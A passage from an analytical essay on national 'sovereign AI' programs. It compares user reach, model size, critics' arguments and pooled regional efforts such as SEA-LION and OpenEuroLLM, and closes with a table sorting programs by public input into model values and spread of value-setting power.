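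Naver, which the government eliminated from its AI model competition in January, is the main exception. Its AI Briefing, which adds AI-written answers to Naver's search results, reaches 30 million people a month, according to the investment research firm Sacra's *NAVER distribution advantage over Wrtn*. That is more people than use ChatGPT's app in South Korea. People see a briefing because they searched for something, so the figure doesn't show that 30 million Koreans ask Naver for advice on family matters. But a domestic company whose services people already open every day can clearly put its AI in front of them.

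OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India the month Sarvam launched its Indus assistant. India is also Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models*. Companies also seem to choose foreign models. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counts 257 AI models on sale worldwide, two of them Indian, and reports that American and Chinese models do almost all of India's AI work. According to Business Standard, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan wants assistants that people mainly speak to, in Indian languages. Such assistants could attract people who don't type easily or don't know English, whom ChatGPT may serve less well.

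Governments can also supply users from their own workforce. A French minister has announced a partnership to give Le Chat to 10,000 civil servants, with the eventual goal of offering it to all 5.7 million public servants, according to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026). If all of them used it, they would outnumber Le Chat's monthly visitors in September 2025 by almost four to one. Most would presumably use it for work, though, and keep using ChatGPT for personal questions.

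#### Three blocs

Domestic assistants dominate in countries that keep American ones out or that American companies don't serve. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes three separate markets. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have much the same users in countries such as the United States, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Chinese products serve China, which excludes foreign chatbots that don't register and follow its censorship rules. In Russia, Western sanctions have restricted American AI tools since 2022, and domestic products filled the gap within two years. The Decoder describes the Russian market as divided between DeepSeek, GigaChat and Alice. Many of the 71 million users of Yandex's browser probably never speak to Alice, but its potential audience is still much larger than Le Chat's.

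AI is therefore already fragmented, but between these three blocs rather than among the 67 countries with sovereign AI projects. A Russian who asks Alice about the war in Ukraine and a Pole who asks ChatGPT will probably get opposing accounts of it, and no institution is trying to bring those answers closer. Spaniards and Indonesians, by contrast, mostly use the same assistant, regardless of what their governments have built.

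The UAE is hard to classify because nobody appears to have published user numbers for assistants based on Falcon, Jais or K2 Think, though Moore ranks the country second in the world for AI use per person.

### How far behind the models are

All the national models built from scratch lag far behind the best models, according to CNAS. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to quality, and some national builders are catching up on this measure. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion. Ghosh (2026) reports in *Made In India AI Sarvam To Build 1-Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam plans a model with a trillion, which would still be just over a third the size of Kimi K3.

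A weaker model can still be the best for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Gordon (2026) interviews Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company, Votee AI, trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Ting argues that governments, the most likely customers for such models, don't need the most powerful ones.

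Ting is probably right about translation and paperwork, but a model's values matter least in these tasks, because a good translation of a tax form is the same whatever the translator thinks about caste. The Indian father who asks about his daughter's wedding doesn't need a frontier model either, since advising him takes tact and knowledge of Indian families more than skill at mathematics. But he probably chose his assistant for other reasons, so a government that wants its model to give this advice has to compete on coding and homework as well, where it is weakest, or reach people through something they already use, as Naver does.

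### Many assistants, like many newspapers

In interviews and talks in 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case for having many AI assistants. He expected people to get nearly all their information through assistants. He argued that no assistant can seem unbiased to everyone, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a free and diverse press. Few organizations can afford to train a base model, so he wanted companies to release their models openly for governments, businesses and communities everywhere to adapt to their own languages and values.

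Meta was then the largest supplier of open models, so the argument suited its interests. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it explains why 23 governments' projects sharing a few base models might still be an improvement. Many newspapers print reports from the same few news agencies and still disagree in their editorials. A critic could answer that the agencies decide which events become news, much as a base model keeps its leanings on subjects that nobody thought to retrain it on. LeCun could reply that an editor who notices a gap can send a reporter, just as a team with open weights can retrain the model.

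The analogy is a bigger problem for national programs than for open models. A diverse press means that a reader in Delhi can buy several newspapers that disagree, not that India has one paper and France another. If every country allowed only its own assistant, nearly 200 different parties would decide what values assistants have, but each user would have no choice of assistant. Russia's market has moved some way in this direction, though Russians can still use DeepSeek. LeCun's argument, like the one from self-determination, therefore supports offering a national model but not imposing one.

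It also assumed that companies would keep releasing strong base models. If Meta and Alibaba stop, anyone who agrees with LeCun has a new reason to want public funding for open-weight models trained from scratch.

### Wasted money, vendors and symbols

Many critics think the programs spend too much for too little independence. Tanner and colleagues accept several reasons for wanting sovereign AI, such as security and support for more languages, but warn of duplicated or stranded investment, fragmented markets and systems that can't work together. They also warn that governments can use sovereign AI for digital authoritarianism. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others, builds only what it feasibly can, and spreads the remaining risk across several suppliers and allies. Brookings, one of the two institutions behind their report, receives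 donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business to successful national programs. The report says donations didn't influence its findings.

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, that no state can maximize three things at once: control over its AI systems, access to the best capabilities, and consistency between its policies on regulation, industry, spending and diplomacy. In their view, a country that insists on control and ends up with poor AI loses sovereignty, because it becomes weaker than countries with better systems. They want governments to secure access to foreign frontier models and build small, local ones where useful.

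The critics are persuasive about data centers and frontier-scale training, which cost billions, but less so about the work that determines a model's values, which costs far less. If ten countries each adapted an open model for the $7.4 million that Taiwan spent on TAIDE, the total would be $74 million. The duplication would be necessary, because the countries couldn't choose values independently if they shared one set of example answers. Relying on access to frontier models also has weaknesses, because the supplier chooses the values and its government can cut off access, as the US did with Anthropic's models.

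Other critics look at who profits. Yew and colleagues describe how companies that now sell "sovereign" clouds, data centers and language models get to define sovereignty in terms of their products. They compare this with the concessions under which American and British companies pumped oil in the Middle East in the 20th century, when the companies had much of the control even though the host countries were legally sovereign. They also cite the scholar Jang, who argues that such products let governments and companies signal a commitment to independence while concealing a global dependence on American firms. The CNAS figures are consistent with this dependence. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, four-fifths of those involve an American company, and NVIDIA supplies processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

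In September 2026, Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain launched an Arabic model. Gordon reports that the Chinese company MiniMax built it. MiniMax probably made many of the choices about the model's values, unless Humain itself chose the answers used to train it.

A government can reply that a purchase can be worthwhile even if the seller profits. NVIDIA's processors don't influence what a model says about marriage. In the oil comparison, the producing countries eventually took control of their oil, partly with skills they had built up under the concessions. Yew and colleagues themselves recommend measuring how much technology the seller transfers to the buyer. By that measure, a contract that trains Saudi engineers to do the next round of post-training is worth much more than one that delivers a finished model.

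A third group of critics sees national models as symbols. Kayser-Bril's title, *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, suggests that governments may want a model for some of the same reasons they want a flag or an airline. Yew and colleagues note that AI investments and alliances also help states win recognition as serious technological powers. The low user numbers fit this explanation, since a prestige project has served its purpose once it launches. But a symbolic model may still be useful later. Whatever the Swiss government's reasons for funding Apertus, a canton now uses it to translate documents. A country that has trained a model also has people who can examine foreign ones, which helps even if nobody uses its own.

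Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, is similarly optimistic about India, unlike most commentators. That optimism may well be justified for India's AI industry. It is harder to defend for India's influence over the values of the assistants Indians use, because more than 100 million Indians use ChatGPT every week.

### Pooled models

Some advocates want groups of countries to build models together. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that regional blocs can build sovereign AI collectively. It cites Singapore's SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM, a European project to train open multilingual models that each country can then fine-tune. Latam-GPT, led from Chile, is a similar effort for Latin America. Yew and colleagues describe a guide that Singapore and Rwanda wrote in 2024 for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. The guide argues that small states become sovereign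 by combining their demand and talent in coalitions, because each would be too weak alone.

Pooling resources helps most with quality. Ten countries with $10 million each can train ten small models or one larger one, and languages with little text, such as Lao, gain from sharing a model with related languages. Pooling doesn't guarantee independence, though. Latam-GPT builds on Llama, and versions of SEA-LION build on Llama and Qwen, so only OpenEuroLLM, which trains from scratch, adds an independent base model.

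Pooling can also hide who decides. Singapore funds SEA-LION, which may benefit Vietnamese and Indonesian users because it handles their languages well. But unless their governments or citizens have a vote on how it answers, it moves value-setting power from California to Singapore. Egyptians have the same complaint about Jais 2. If each member country did have a real vote, a large majority could overrule a small country. Bulgarians, whose answers existing models already match worst, would have reason to worry about a model based on a European average.

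The best answer to both objections is for a region to pool the expensive work of collecting text and training the base model, while each country writes its own example answers. This would keep the cost low and still let many countries set values. OpenEuroLLM plans to divide the work this way, but nothing in its plan guarantees that countries will consult their publics when they write the answers.

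Members of a pooled project would also have to agree on at least some answers, so they would need a procedure for settling questions that cross borders. Separate national models can't provide one, and its absence defines fragmentation. China, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all claim islands in the South China Sea. If Southeast Asian governments jointly controlled SEA-LION, they would have to decide how it answers Filipino and Vietnamese students who ask about the islands. They might have it list every country's claims, which would be more informative than two models that each present only one country's. They might also have it decline to answer, since the region's governments usually avoid such disputes in public.

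### Where the programs stand

The table below sorts the main programs by whether they have spread value-setting power and whether they have put their values to the public. A program counts as spreading power only if its developers decide the answers independently and many people use the result. It counts as putting its values to the public if it asked at least some members of the public about the values themselves, because a strict test of deliberation would leave the first column almost empty.

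| | Some of the public had a say in the values | The public had no say in the values |
|---|---|---|
| Power remains concentrated | Switzerland's Apertus; Taiwan's TAIDE; OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments | India's Sarvam and BharatGen; France's Mistral; the UAE's models; South Korea's competition; localized versions of ChatGPT |
| Power has spread | None | Russia's Alice and GigaChat |

Most of the programs in the top row fall short because too few people use them. Sarvam, Mistral and the Swiss team can all decide how their models answer, and Mistral has supplied base models to other countries, but their assistants have few users. France is closest to the lower row because it has a substantial audience of 1.5 million visitors a month, which the plan for civil servants could multiply. South Korea would also be close if Naver's search briefings counted as an assistant. The UAE's position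 is provisional until someone publishes user numbers. TAIDE lacks a large audience and also depends on Llama, and it is unclear whether its builders used what the citizens' workshops produced.

Russia is in the lower row because American assistants are largely absent there, and some of its models are still built on Qwen. China would be in that row too if it were not one of the two countries from which value-setting power was supposed to spread. In both Russia and China, the state has named the values that models must respect, and the public had no part in choosing them.

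Programs could fill the empty cell, which combines public input on values with wide use, in two ways. Switzerland and Taiwan have already asked some of their people about values, but would need many more of them to use the models. Mistral and Naver already have users, or a way to reach them, and would need to ask those people what the models should say. The second route is easier. Taiwan held its 2024 assembly in a single day, while no government has yet found a way to persuade most of its citizens to leave ChatGPT voluntarily.
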